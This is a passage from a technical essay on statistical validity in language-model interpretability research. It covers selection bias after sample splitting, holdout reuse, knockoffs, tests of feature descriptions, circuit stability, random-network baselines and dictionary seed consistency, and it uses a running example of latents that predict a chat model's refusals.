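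Suppose a latent has a typical magnitude of 1 on 499 prompts and a value of 100 on the 500th. That last prompt supplies about 95% of the latent's variation, so it almost determines the slope. The fitted line passes close to it and leaves a small residual. If the noise is equally large everywhere, the basic sandwich formula then gives a robust standard error about 0.3 times the right size, and a 90% interval has coverage of roughly 40%. Buja and colleagues say that the formula is very sensitive to outlying observations and call this an open problem. A version called HC2, which they use for their Los Angeles data, enlarges the residuals of influential observations. This corrects the average error here, but the result still depends heavily on a single residual.

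The researcher can avoid the problem by capping the latent at a threshold chosen on the selection half, or by recording only whether it fires. The interval then covers the coefficient of the capped or binary latent, which may predict refusals just as well.

### When the response is the model's own output

A researcher might record the probability that the model assigns to beginning its reply with a refusal, instead of labelling a sampled reply. This probability is a deterministic function of the prompt, so it has no noise in the usual sense. The residuals from the refit come from curvature that a linear regression can't fit and from information in the prompt that the ten latents leave out.

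Estimates still vary from one sample of prompts to another. In the earlier example where y is exactly x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope estimated from 500 observations has a standard error of 0.0145. The textbook formula gives 0.0115, so a nominal 90% interval has only about 81% coverage. The robust formula works in large samples, and Buja and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal even when the response is a deterministic curve.

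Data thinning and conditional inference after the lasso are less reliable because they require random noise, which a deterministic output lacks. The approximation error that takes the place of this noise depends on the prompt.

The interval also has a narrower meaning, because all the uncertainty comes from not having run every prompt in the population. If the population were a fixed benchmark of 5,000 prompts, a researcher who ran them all would know the projection coefficients exactly and need no intervals.

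### What each guarantee needs

| Condition | One split, projection coefficient | Averaged splits, full-model coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary fixed in advance | Needed | Needed |
| Independent prompts | Needed, or many independent templates | Needed, or a variance formula adapted to templates |
| No near-duplicate latents | Among the selected latents | Among all candidates |
| No extreme values | Needed, but capping helps | Needed, but capping helps |
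| Correct linear or logistic model | Not needed | Needed |
| Few non-zero coefficients, nearly all found | Not needed | Needed |

The guarantee for a single split still holds when the predictors are activations. Researchers can meet most of its conditions through how they choose and split the prompts, and can check the rest on the selection half. The guarantee for averaged splits is doubtful because its last two conditions concern how the model computes its output, which is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

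Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give similar advice for representations that an analyst tunes on a separate part of the data. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results would use all the observations, but the average is valid only if the scores fitted on the two parts approach the same limit. They therefore recommend using one split for the interval and repeating the split only to check whether the tuning is unstable.

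## Where does selection bias re-enter after the data have been split?

The guarantee for a single split holds only if the estimation half has no influence on what the researcher decides to test. Ranking the latents is only one of those decisions. Before ranking them, the researcher trains or downloads a dictionary, picks a layer and a token position, collects prompts and discards some latents. Afterwards, the researcher names the selected latents and writes a claim about them. Any of these steps can accidentally use data from the estimation half.

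Making a choice based on the responses in the estimation half (here, the refusal labels) biases the interval just as double dipping does, but using only the prompts is usually much less serious. If refusal is unrelated to the latents, the latents' values contain no information about the labels, so a test of association keeps its false positive rate no matter how the researcher used those values to choose what to test.

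| Step | Safe | Biased or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding latents | By average activation | By association with refusal on the estimation half |
| Choosing a layer, token position and dictionary | In advance or on the selection half | By comparing results on the estimation half |
| Training the dictionary | On other text | On the estimation prompts, especially with their labels |
| Splitting the prompts | Once, keeping related prompts together | With copies on both sides, or repeatedly until a result appears |
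| Revising the analysis | With new prompts | With the same estimation half, after seeing its results |
| Using a public benchmark | If it has not guided earlier choices | If earlier papers chose the latents on it |
| Naming a latent | With a test of the name on new prompts | From estimation-half examples alone |

### Discarding latents by how often they fire

Suppose the researcher averages each latent over all 1,000 prompts and keeps the 2,000 latents with the highest averages. This filter doesn't use the refusal data, so it doesn't bias a test of association for the remaining latents, but it can change the question being studied. The researcher can no longer discover that a dropped latent, such as one for a rare kind of request, predicts refusal. The filter can also change the coefficients of the remaining latents. In the earlier two-latent example, dropping latent A moves latent B's coefficient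 from 0 to 0.8. Dropping prompts has a similar effect, because a coefficient estimated only on prompts where the latent fires describes a different population.

Filtering latents on the estimation half invalidates intervals for projection coefficients more easily than tests of no association. In the earlier example, where y is exactly x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope estimated from 500 observations has a correlation of about 0.71 with the sample average of x. If a latent like x passed the filter only when its estimation-half average was at least one standard error above its true mean, a 90% interval would cover the true slope about 77% of the time. Filtering on the selection half avoids this problem and has no downside.

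### Choosing a layer, a token position and a dictionary

A researcher chooses which layer to study, which token to read activations at (such as the last token of the request, just before the reply), and which dictionary to use, since a layer may have several. Each combination of these choices is a recipe. Suppose the researcher runs 20 recipes on the estimation half, each producing one coefficient, and reports the one with the largest absolute z-score. If none of the recipes predicts refusal and the estimates are independent, an ordinary 95% interval for the reported coefficient contains the true value, zero, only 36% of the time.

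Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give an interval that is valid for any choice among M recipes, even if the analyst simply picks the most pleasing estimate:

θ̂_j ± c · SE_j,

where j is the chosen recipe and c is the 95th percentile of the largest absolute value among M standard normal draws. The draws have the same correlations as the M estimates. The value of c is never more than the Bonferroni value, which for M = 20 is about 3.02 instead of the usual 1.96. Choosing freely among 20 recipes therefore makes the interval at most 54% wider. If each recipe has ten coefficients and the researcher might report any of them, M is 200 and the Bonferroni value is 3.66.

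The actual cost is often lower because recipes overlap. In the Amazon demand study, seven combinations of text, images and attributes gave these 95% intervals for the selected combination:

| Interval | Range | Approximate critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.165 to −1.092 | 1.96 |
| Valid for any choice among the seven | −1.171 to −1.086 | 2.28 |
| Bonferroni | −1.179 to −1.078 | 2.69 |

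The guarantee holds for large samples and a fixed list of recipes, each of which must give a valid interval on its own. The list has to include every recipe the researcher might have reported, even abandoned ones. A recipe invented after seeing the first 20 results isn't covered.

### Tuning the representation itself

Analysts often adapt a representation to their data, for instance by fine-tuning the network that produces it, rather than just choosing one from a list. The quantity they estimate then changes with the representation. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose three approaches to this problem, developed for representations used as controls.

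In fixed-menu fine-tuning, the analyst decides in advance which encoders and prediction methods the procedure can use, then fits them separately within each training fold. The target is the effect implied by the best prediction possible from the whole menu combined, so it doesn't depend on which encoder does best in a particular fold. All the data contribute to the estimate, but the fitted functions must approach their ideal versions fast enough. A procedure that finally picks a single encoder usually approaches something narrower than the best combined prediction. The paper therefore recommends mixing the best candidate with one other, which also keeps the excess loss to the order of (log M)/n instead of √((log M)/n). With M = 20 candidates and n = 1,000 observations, these are about 0.003 and 0.055.

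Joint-loss tuning lets the representation differ between folds. In each fold, the analyst chooses the representation that minimises

(error in predicting the outcome)/V_Y + (loss for the balancing weight)/V_α,

where V_Y and V_α are fixed scales that put the two losses on a common footing. Both losses matter because the bias from omitted information is a product of two errors, as the previous section explained, and good predictions of the outcome control only one of them. The target is the average of the folds' own targets, so it moves with the data. The fitted scores must converge to some limit, though they can do so slowly. This fails if several representations perform about equally well and the folds keep picking different ones. Selecting one recipe for all the folds removes the disagreement, and the interval for M recipes accounts for that selection.

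In the remaining approach, the analyst tunes the representation on one part of the data, freezes it, and estimates on the rest. The tuning can take any form, including searching prompts, fine-tuning encoders or inspecting examples by hand. Setting aside a fifth to a half of the data for tuning makes the standard errors roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times as large.

On the Amazon data, the three approaches gave price responses of −1.129, −1.129 and −1.146, with standard errors of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.022. This is weak evidence that they would agree in other applications, because the choice of representation hardly affected the estimate here, even without tuning. In the joint-loss analysis, the best recipe beat the next one by only 0.007, with a standard error of 0.018, so the paper reports the wider interval.

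A separate sample is the natural choice for a claim about a specific latent, because the alternatives may not estimate an effect for that latent alone. A fixed menu of layers and dictionaries would give a target that combines all of them, and joint-loss tuning could average over different latents selected in different folds.

### Dictionaries trained on the test prompts

Training a dictionary on the estimation prompts without their labels doesn't create an association with refusal where none exists. But some latents may fit peculiarities of those prompts, for example by firing on a single memorised one. Their values would then be distributed differently on new prompts, and the coefficient might not apply to them. If the dictionary was trained on a vast amount of text that included a few of the 500 estimation prompts, the effect is probably negligible.

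Using the labels of the estimation prompts is far worse. If a researcher fits a direction to the refusal labels of 500 estimation prompts, using 100 activations that have nothing to do with refusal, the direction will still explain about 20% of the variation in those labels. That is a correlation of about 0.45, with a z-score of about 11. Anyone who fine-tunes an encoder to predict refusal therefore has to keep the estimation prompts out of the training data.

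Splitting can fail for a different reason when the learned features are clusters. Neufeld and colleagues explain that clustering the selection half does not label the held-out observations. The analyst has to assign those labels using the held-out data, which makes an ordinary test on the same data invalid.

For example, suppose one activation follows a standard normal distribution across prompts, with no separate groups. A clustering algorithm splits the selection half of the data into two clusters, with a cutoff near zero. The researcher then assigns each of 500 estimation prompts to the nearer cluster and compares the average activation in the two groups. The averages are about 0.8 and −0.8, a difference of about 30 standard errors. New prompts would show the same difference, but it results from the cutoff and is not evidence that two kinds of prompt exist.

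Neufeld and colleagues recommend data thinning or conditional inference for this problem. They tested 1,000 genes in a dataset with two real types of blood cell. The ordinary test after clustering gave p-values below 0.01 for 800 genes, while the corrected methods did so for between 644 and 714.

A latent's value on a held-out prompt is computed from that prompt's activations, so comparing those same activations between prompts where the latent fires and prompts where it doesn't would be circular. Testing whether the latent predicts refusal avoids this problem because the refusal labels weren't used to compute the latent's values. Predicting one latent from another in the same layer is an intermediate case. The interval would still cover the projection coefficient, but the coefficient could be nonzero solely because the two latents' definitions overlap.

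### Copied prompts and repeated splits

Exact copies of a prompt, like variants of one template, bring selection bias back when they land in both halves. This can easily happen when a researcher merges several prompt collections. Suppose 30% of the estimation half consists of copies of selection prompts with the same labels. A latent with no real association that scored 4 in the selection half will then score 1.2 on average in the estimation half, and its 90% interval will cover the true value only about 68% of the time. Removing duplicates before the split solves this, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find.

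Selection bias also returns when a researcher repeats the split until a result appears, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues warn. For a latent with no association, a 90% interval from one even split has a 10% chance of excluding zero. With ten even splits, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero rises to about 49%. If each split led to a different, unrelated latent, the chance would be about 65%.

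### Using the estimation half again

A researcher who finds nothing on the estimation half may go back to the selection half, choose other latents and try again. The new choice depends on the earlier result, so it is no longer independent of the estimation half. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists other common examples, including tuning a method's settings, deciding when to stop training, and selecting features on the holdout set (data kept apart for testing).

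*The reusable holdout*, a shorter paper from 2015, simulated 10,000 variables and random labels, with 10,000 observations in each half. The analyst selected variables that correlated with the label on the training half, and kept only those with a large enough correlation of the same sign on the holdout half. The analyst then combined them into a classifier and measured its accuracy on the same holdout half. When the classifier used 500 variables, its reported accuracy was above 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Cross-validation and the bootstrap don't solve this problem if the analyst uses the same data to check the variables and to test the classifier.

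A short calculation shows how such a mild check can introduce so much bias. Suppose the correlation threshold is one standard error, or 0.01. About 504 of the 10,000 variables will pass on both halves by chance, with an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. Each correlation is negligible, but adding up about 500 such variables puts the average score 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which gives an accuracy of 63%.

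The proposed solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits how much the analyst learns about the holdout half:

1. The analyst proposes a statistic that is the average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares its averages on the training and holdout halves.
3. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
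4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The number of statistics it can validate grows exponentially with the size of the holdout half, as long as the number of failures in step 3 grows no faster than the square of that size. In a second simulation, with 20 weakly informative variables, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

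Thresholdout is less suitable for the refusal study. It validates averages, so it doesn't directly give an interval for a regression coefficient. It also needs a large sample. The simulations used a threshold of 0.04. If a probe is right 50% of the time and each half has 500 prompts, sampling error alone would make its measured accuracy differ between the halves by more than 0.04 about a fifth of the time.

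Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on the number of answers the analyst could have received. If the answers take k bits to describe, they can lead to at most 2^k later analyses. If each analysis has an error rate of β when chosen in advance, the overall error rate is at most 2^k β. Suppose a researcher runs up to 100 yes-or-no checks on the estimation half, such as whether the latents selected separately on the two halves largely overlap, and stops after the first unexpected answer. There are 101 possible sequences of answers, so a final interval with an error rate of 10%/101 keeps the overall error rate at or below 10%. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 3.29.

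*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that also gives only yes-or-no answers and can test a wider class of hypotheses than Thresholdout. The method is designed for confirming hypotheses before publication, after the scientist has explored a separate set of data.

### Benchmarks that earlier papers used

Selection bias can re-enter through an earlier study that used the same data, even if the researcher has never looked at the estimation half. Suppose a paper picked latent 9,041 because it had a z-score of 4 on a public set of 1,000 prompts. A second team reads the paper, splits the same prompts at random, and tests that latent on one half. Even if the latent is unrelated to refusal, its expected z-score in that half is about 2.8, and a 90% interval has only about a 5% chance of including zero. Splitting doesn't remove the bias because the prompts in both halves contributed to the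 original choice.

The same can happen with a layer or a ranking method that became popular because it worked well on the benchmark. Dwork and colleagues cite the ImageNet image-recognition competition as an example of this kind of test-set reuse. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps a competition's leaderboard accurate when entrants submit repeatedly. Such methods need an organiser who controls access to the test data, and nobody can control access once the prompts and labels are public. It is usually easier to write or sample new prompts when studying refusal.

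### Naming a latent

After estimating the coefficients, a researcher might read the 20 estimation prompts on which latent 9,041 is highest, notice that most mention explosives, and report that "the explosives latent predicts refusal". Naming the latent doesn't change its values, so the interval remains valid, but it supports only the claim that latent 9,041 predicts refusal. The name adds a second claim, that the latent represents explosives, which the researcher fitted to those 20 prompts and hasn't tested.

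A fair test would use new prompts about explosives and about similar topics, such as fireworks and industrial chemistry. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of a language model's neurons by having another model use them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. But random text is an easy comparison, because the description "chemistry" might separate passages about explosives from random ones almost as well as "explosives" does.

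The examples that make a feature fire can also give an incomplete picture of what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

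The original interval no longer applies if the researcher changes the predictor to fit its new name, for instance by merging two latents that both seem to be about explosives. Estimating the merged predictor on the same prompts would reuse the estimation half again.

### Neurons as predictors fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own neurons, which are the units in its feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by a single number, its activation. Training the model fixes its neurons, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size either.

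Researchers had largely moved away from neurons because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but recent work makes neurons more attractive as predictors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a feature set as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, although some have several.

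Using neurons instead of latents still means searching through many candidates. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons in 36 layers, according to *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records what happens when each neuron's activation is artificially raised or lowered. This is 27 times the number of latents in the refusal example. If none of the neurons predicted refusal and their z-scores were independent, the highest absolute z-score would still exceed 4.8 half of the time. Choosing one layer in advance would leave 12,288 neurons and lower the median of the highest absolute z-score from 4.8 to about 4.0.

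The researcher also has to decide how to turn a neuron into a predictor. Its positive and negative activations can have different roles, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of activations. The predictor could therefore be the raw activation, its positive part or an indicator for extreme values. A researcher who compares these on the estimation half has to count each as a separate recipe.

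Neurons make it easier to choose predictors without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

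If a researcher chose ten neurons for the refusal study in this way, none of the 1,000 refusal labels would have influenced the choice. All 1,000 prompts could then be used in the regression, without the 41% increase in standard errors that an even split causes. But if the researcher tried several descriptions of refusal and kept the neurons that predicted the labels best, the labels would influence the choice, and the comparison would have to be made on a separate selection half.

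## What have statistical tests of language-model features found so far?

Three studies from 2025 searched hundreds or thousands of dictionary features and tried to control the errors in what they reported. None of them selected features on one half of the data and gave confidence intervals for refitted coefficients on the other half. One came closest by testing written descriptions of features on held-out text. The other two searched and tested on the same data and relied on a correction.

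### Competing against synthetic copies

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the predictors. They keep the predictors' correlations, but the analyst generates them without looking at the response, so they carry no extra information about it. A predictor counts as a discovery only if it clearly beats its own copy. The steps are:

1. Generate a copy of every latent. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and copies unchanged.
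2. Fit a lasso regression of the response on the originals and copies together.
3. Score each latent by W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|, where b_j is its own coefficient and b̃_j is its copy's.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) is at most q, the target false discovery rate. Report every latent with W ≥ t.

If a latent adds no information about the response beyond what the other latents provide, it can't be distinguished from its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above t. This argument requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the latents, but unlike Fei and Li's averaged estimator, it doesn't require a linear model or the assumption that few latents matter.

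Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Out of 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

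The weakest point is how Enkhbayar generated the copies. They were drawn from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents, but many latents are exactly zero on most sentences. The latent with the third-highest score is nonzero on only 5.2% of sentences, while its copy is almost never exactly zero.

This mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose one latent measures how harsh a review's wording is, a second fires only when the first passes some level, and reviews turn from positive to negative at that level. The second latent adds no information to the first, but a linear regression will still use it, because a straight line can't reproduce the jump. A normally distributed copy of the second latent has the right correlation with the first but no jump, so the regression will usually give the copy less weight than the original. Better copies should be possible,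 since researchers can learn how a model's latents are distributed by running it on as much unlabelled text as they need.

Even with perfect copies, the 10% rate would hold only on average over repetitions of the whole study. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the method doesn't guarantee this for any particular list. The copies are also random, and the study used only one random seed, so another draw could give a different list, just as another split could.

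The claim that 75% of the latents are noise doesn't follow either, because a relevant latent can fail to score higher than its copy for lack of data. The scores also suggest that the list is incomplete. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. With perfect copies, irrelevant latents would have about as many positive scores as negative ones, so at most about 180 of the positive scores would come from irrelevant latents, leaving roughly 150 or more from relevant ones. Half of the irrelevant latents are expected to score below zero by chance, but Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores, which go down to −0.445, as a sign that some latents are misleading.

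Enkhbayar reports an effect size of 1.79 standard deviations between the scores of selected and unselected latents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because sorting latents by score and comparing the top with the rest guarantees a gap. The same calculation on pure normal noise, with the top quarter selected, gives an effect size of about 2.7.

The other figure is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar attributes it in one place to the 129 selected latents and in another to all 512 latents plus their copies, which makes 1,024 predictors. An unpenalised linear classifier given 1,024 columns of random noise would classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences correctly. The lasso penalty lowers that 72%, but only held-out sentences could show how much of the 77.4% is due to overfitting.

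A latent's score also depends on which other latents are in the regression. The search left out 32,256 latents, so some of the 129 could be stand-ins for omitted ones, as latent B was for latent A.

### Testing a description on held-out text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, set data aside. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for features of text that predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks:

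1. Train a dictionary on text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produces to summarise each text.
2. Use the lasso to select a fixed number of latents that predict the outcome.
3. Ask a language model to describe what distinguishes texts on which a latent is high from those on which it is low. Generate several descriptions and keep the one that best separates 100 texts of each kind.
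4. Test the descriptions on held-out texts.

The three real datasets were pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress labelled by party. The held-out parts contained about 4,400, 10,000 and 12,000 items. Of 60 descriptions, 45 significantly predicted the outcome, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, while headlines containing a question to the reader got fewer.

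This design handles the naming problem from the previous section, because the held-out test applies to the description rather than the latent. Movva and colleagues also prove how far the two can differ. Define the separation of a latent as the difference in average outcome between texts where it fires and texts where it doesn't, and define the separation of a description in the same way. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the two separations differ by at most

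(1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(description absent), P(latent silent)),

where recall is how often the description fits when the latent fires, and precision is how often the latent fires when the description fits. Suppose both are 80% and the latent fires on 5% of texts. The bound is then about 0.21. A latent with a separation of 0.30 therefore has a description with a separation of at least 0.09, but for a latent with a separation of 0.15 the bound guarantees nothing. The description needs its own test.

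The other 15 descriptions failed even though the lasso had selected their latents. The lasso may have selected them by chance, the descriptions may have been poor, or the held-out sample may have been too small, and we can't tell which from the count alone. The tests would be too lenient if speeches by the same politician were in both the training and held-out parts, just as they would be if prompts sharing a template were in both. The dictionary describes the embeddings of a general-purpose model, so the results are about headlines and speeches, not how a language model produces its output.

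### Testing 12,005 latents at once

In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) treats latents as outcomes rather than predictors. In the main example, people read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. A random half saw a version in which the writer had read an article before joining. Everyone then wrote why they thought the writer had joined, and Carlson tested which latents of Google's Gemma 2 2B fired more often on one group's answers than the other's.

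Each latent's effect is a simple difference between two randomised groups, so it doesn't depend on which other latents the analyst includes. With 1,033 answers and 12,005 latents, the remaining problem is the number of tests. Carlson controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, which for k = 1 is the familywise error rate. The threshold comes from a bootstrap:

1. Record for each answer whether each latent fires on any token, and compute a t-statistic for every latent.
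2. Multiply each answer's deviations from the average by a random normal number. Use the same number for all the latents in an answer, which preserves the dependence between them.
3. Recompute all the statistics, note the k-th largest in absolute value, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Report every latent whose original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these values.

With k = 1, two latents passed. Both fired about 13 percentage points more often in the group whose tweet mentioned reading an article first. Their t-statistics were 4.80 and 5.02, so a Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of about 4.60, would have found the same two. With k = 5, Carlson's bootstrap found 11 latents. The corresponding Bonferroni-style rule tests each latent at 5 × 5%/12,005, a threshold of about 4.26, and would have found only three.

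The guarantee allows up to four of the 11 to be false, and the probability of five or more being false is at most about 5%. The proof also applies only to large samples, because it requires (log pn)⁵/n to shrink towards zero, where p is the number of latents and n the number of answers. In this study that ratio is about 1,100. For larger k, the condition includes an extra factor of k⁸. Such conditions are often far stricter than necessary, but this one gives little reassurance that the guarantee holds with 1,033 answers.

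Most of the 11 latents concern articles, which is unsurprising because one group had just read about an article. Carlson draws more interesting conclusions from the latents' descriptions, which a language model wrote. The model described one latent as responding to "partial or incomplete reading of an article", and Carlson suggests that mentioning the article may have made the person seem ignorant. The model based each description on the answers that activated the latent most, and nobody tested the descriptions on new answers, so the statistical guarantee covers the latent but not this interpretation.

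In a second example, Carlson analysed 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by..." and reports 818 discoveries among 3,915 latents. The null hypothesis for each latent was that it never fires, which a single firing disproves. Carlson had already removed the latents that never fired, so all 3,915 null hypotheses were known to be false before the test. The simultaneous confidence intervals are more useful than the count. For example, the interval for how often a monetary policy latent fires on such answers is 22% to 36%. It extends about 3.6 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

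### Errors that don't shrink with more data

All three studies address the risk that a search turns up chance findings. Other errors remain even with unlimited prompts, because they come from the choice of method, the dictionary or the description. Researchers have developed separate checks for these errors.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs | Chance findings among overlapping latents | Badly made copies, relevant latents outside the search, wrong names |
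| Held-out test of a description | Lucky selection and poor descriptions | Whether a model uses the feature |
| Simultaneous tests of all latents | Chance findings anywhere in the dictionary | Wrong names, uninformative null hypotheses |
| Repeating the search on resampled prompts | Selections that depend on a few prompts | Mistakes that recur in every sample |
| Randomly initialised networks | Associations that don't depend on training | Whether a trained network uses what it encodes |
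| Dictionaries from other random seeds | Latents peculiar to one training run | Latents that every run gets wrong in the same way |
| Deliberate counterexamples | Names that describe only a correlate | Associations in ordinary text that arose by chance |

### Circuits that change with the sample

A confidence interval from a single split treats the selected set as fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the selection varies. It studies circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a network that are supposed to account for a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. To find a circuit, researchers replace each connection's value with its value on an altered prompt and score the connection by how much the output changes. They then average the scores over many prompts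 and keep a small set of high-scoring connections.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each, for three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, and the average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

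| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

It is odd that bootstrap samples gave the least overlap, since two of them should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues interpret the result as sensitivity to exactly which prompts are in the sample. But the rows may not be fully comparable. For example, the paraphrasing experiment left out one of the three tasks.

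They also stress that a single connection's score varies widely between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half the mean, and with a popular fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over enough prompts can make this variation small. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. The cutoff is probably a bigger problem, because when many connections have similar averages, small errors determine which of them are included in the circuit.

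The choice of method had an even larger effect than the sample. On the task with years, two versions of the search gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the same Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet both matched the full model's behaviour about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of prompts, so testing more prompts would not settle which circuit is right.

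Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The researcher in the refusal study could similarly repeat the ranking on resamples of the selection half. If latent 9,041 made the top ten in only 30% of the resamples, its interval from the estimation half would still be valid, but presenting the ten selected latents as *the* refusal latents would be misleading.

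### The same probe on an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also covers a problem that corrections for multiple testing don't solve. A probe can reach high accuracy on held-out text even when the network has learned nothing, because random layers preserve much of the information in the words. The proposed test runs the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and computes

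p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

In the first experiment, researchers trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, using 1,000 sentences and cross-validation. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

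A third experiment used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layer, the figure for the random networks had fallen to about 38%, and the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above them. So training had given the later layers geographical structure that random ones lack, but much of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

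A confidence interval can't reveal this problem because the association is real in both the trained and the random network. The researcher makes an error only by citing the association as evidence of something the model learned to compute. It would also be wrong to conclude that the trained network doesn't use the information, since it may well use information that a random network would also preserve.

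A randomly weighted chat model doesn't refuse anything, so the refusal study would need an adapted version of the test. The researcher could keep the real model's refusal labels and try to predict them from a random network's activations on the same prompts. If those activations predicted the labels as well as the selected latents do, the latents might add little information beyond the wording of the request.

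### Dictionaries trained from another seed

An interval for latent 9,041 doesn't cover dictionaries trained from another seed (the number that sets the random starting values), which can contain different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the seed. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three models. They view a dictionary as a useful way to break activations down rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

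Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity, where 1 means that two latents point in the same direction. For dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80.

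Differences in method explain some of the apparent conflict between the two results. Paulo and Belrose counted shared latents, whereas Song and colleagues averaged similarities, so partial matches raised their figure. Song and colleagues also used a much smaller dictionary and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The studies do disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues got the best agreement from TopK dictionaries, which allow a fixed number of latents to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than an older design that penalises the total size of the activations.

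In Song and colleagues' data, agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fires:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

This matters for refusals because a latent for one unusual kind of dangerous request would be near the top of the table. Descriptions were also unstable, and a language model rated their similarity 8.3 out of 10 for the best-matched pairs and 1.7 for the worst-matched. Song and colleagues caution that even a consistent dictionary can give a false picture of how the model works.

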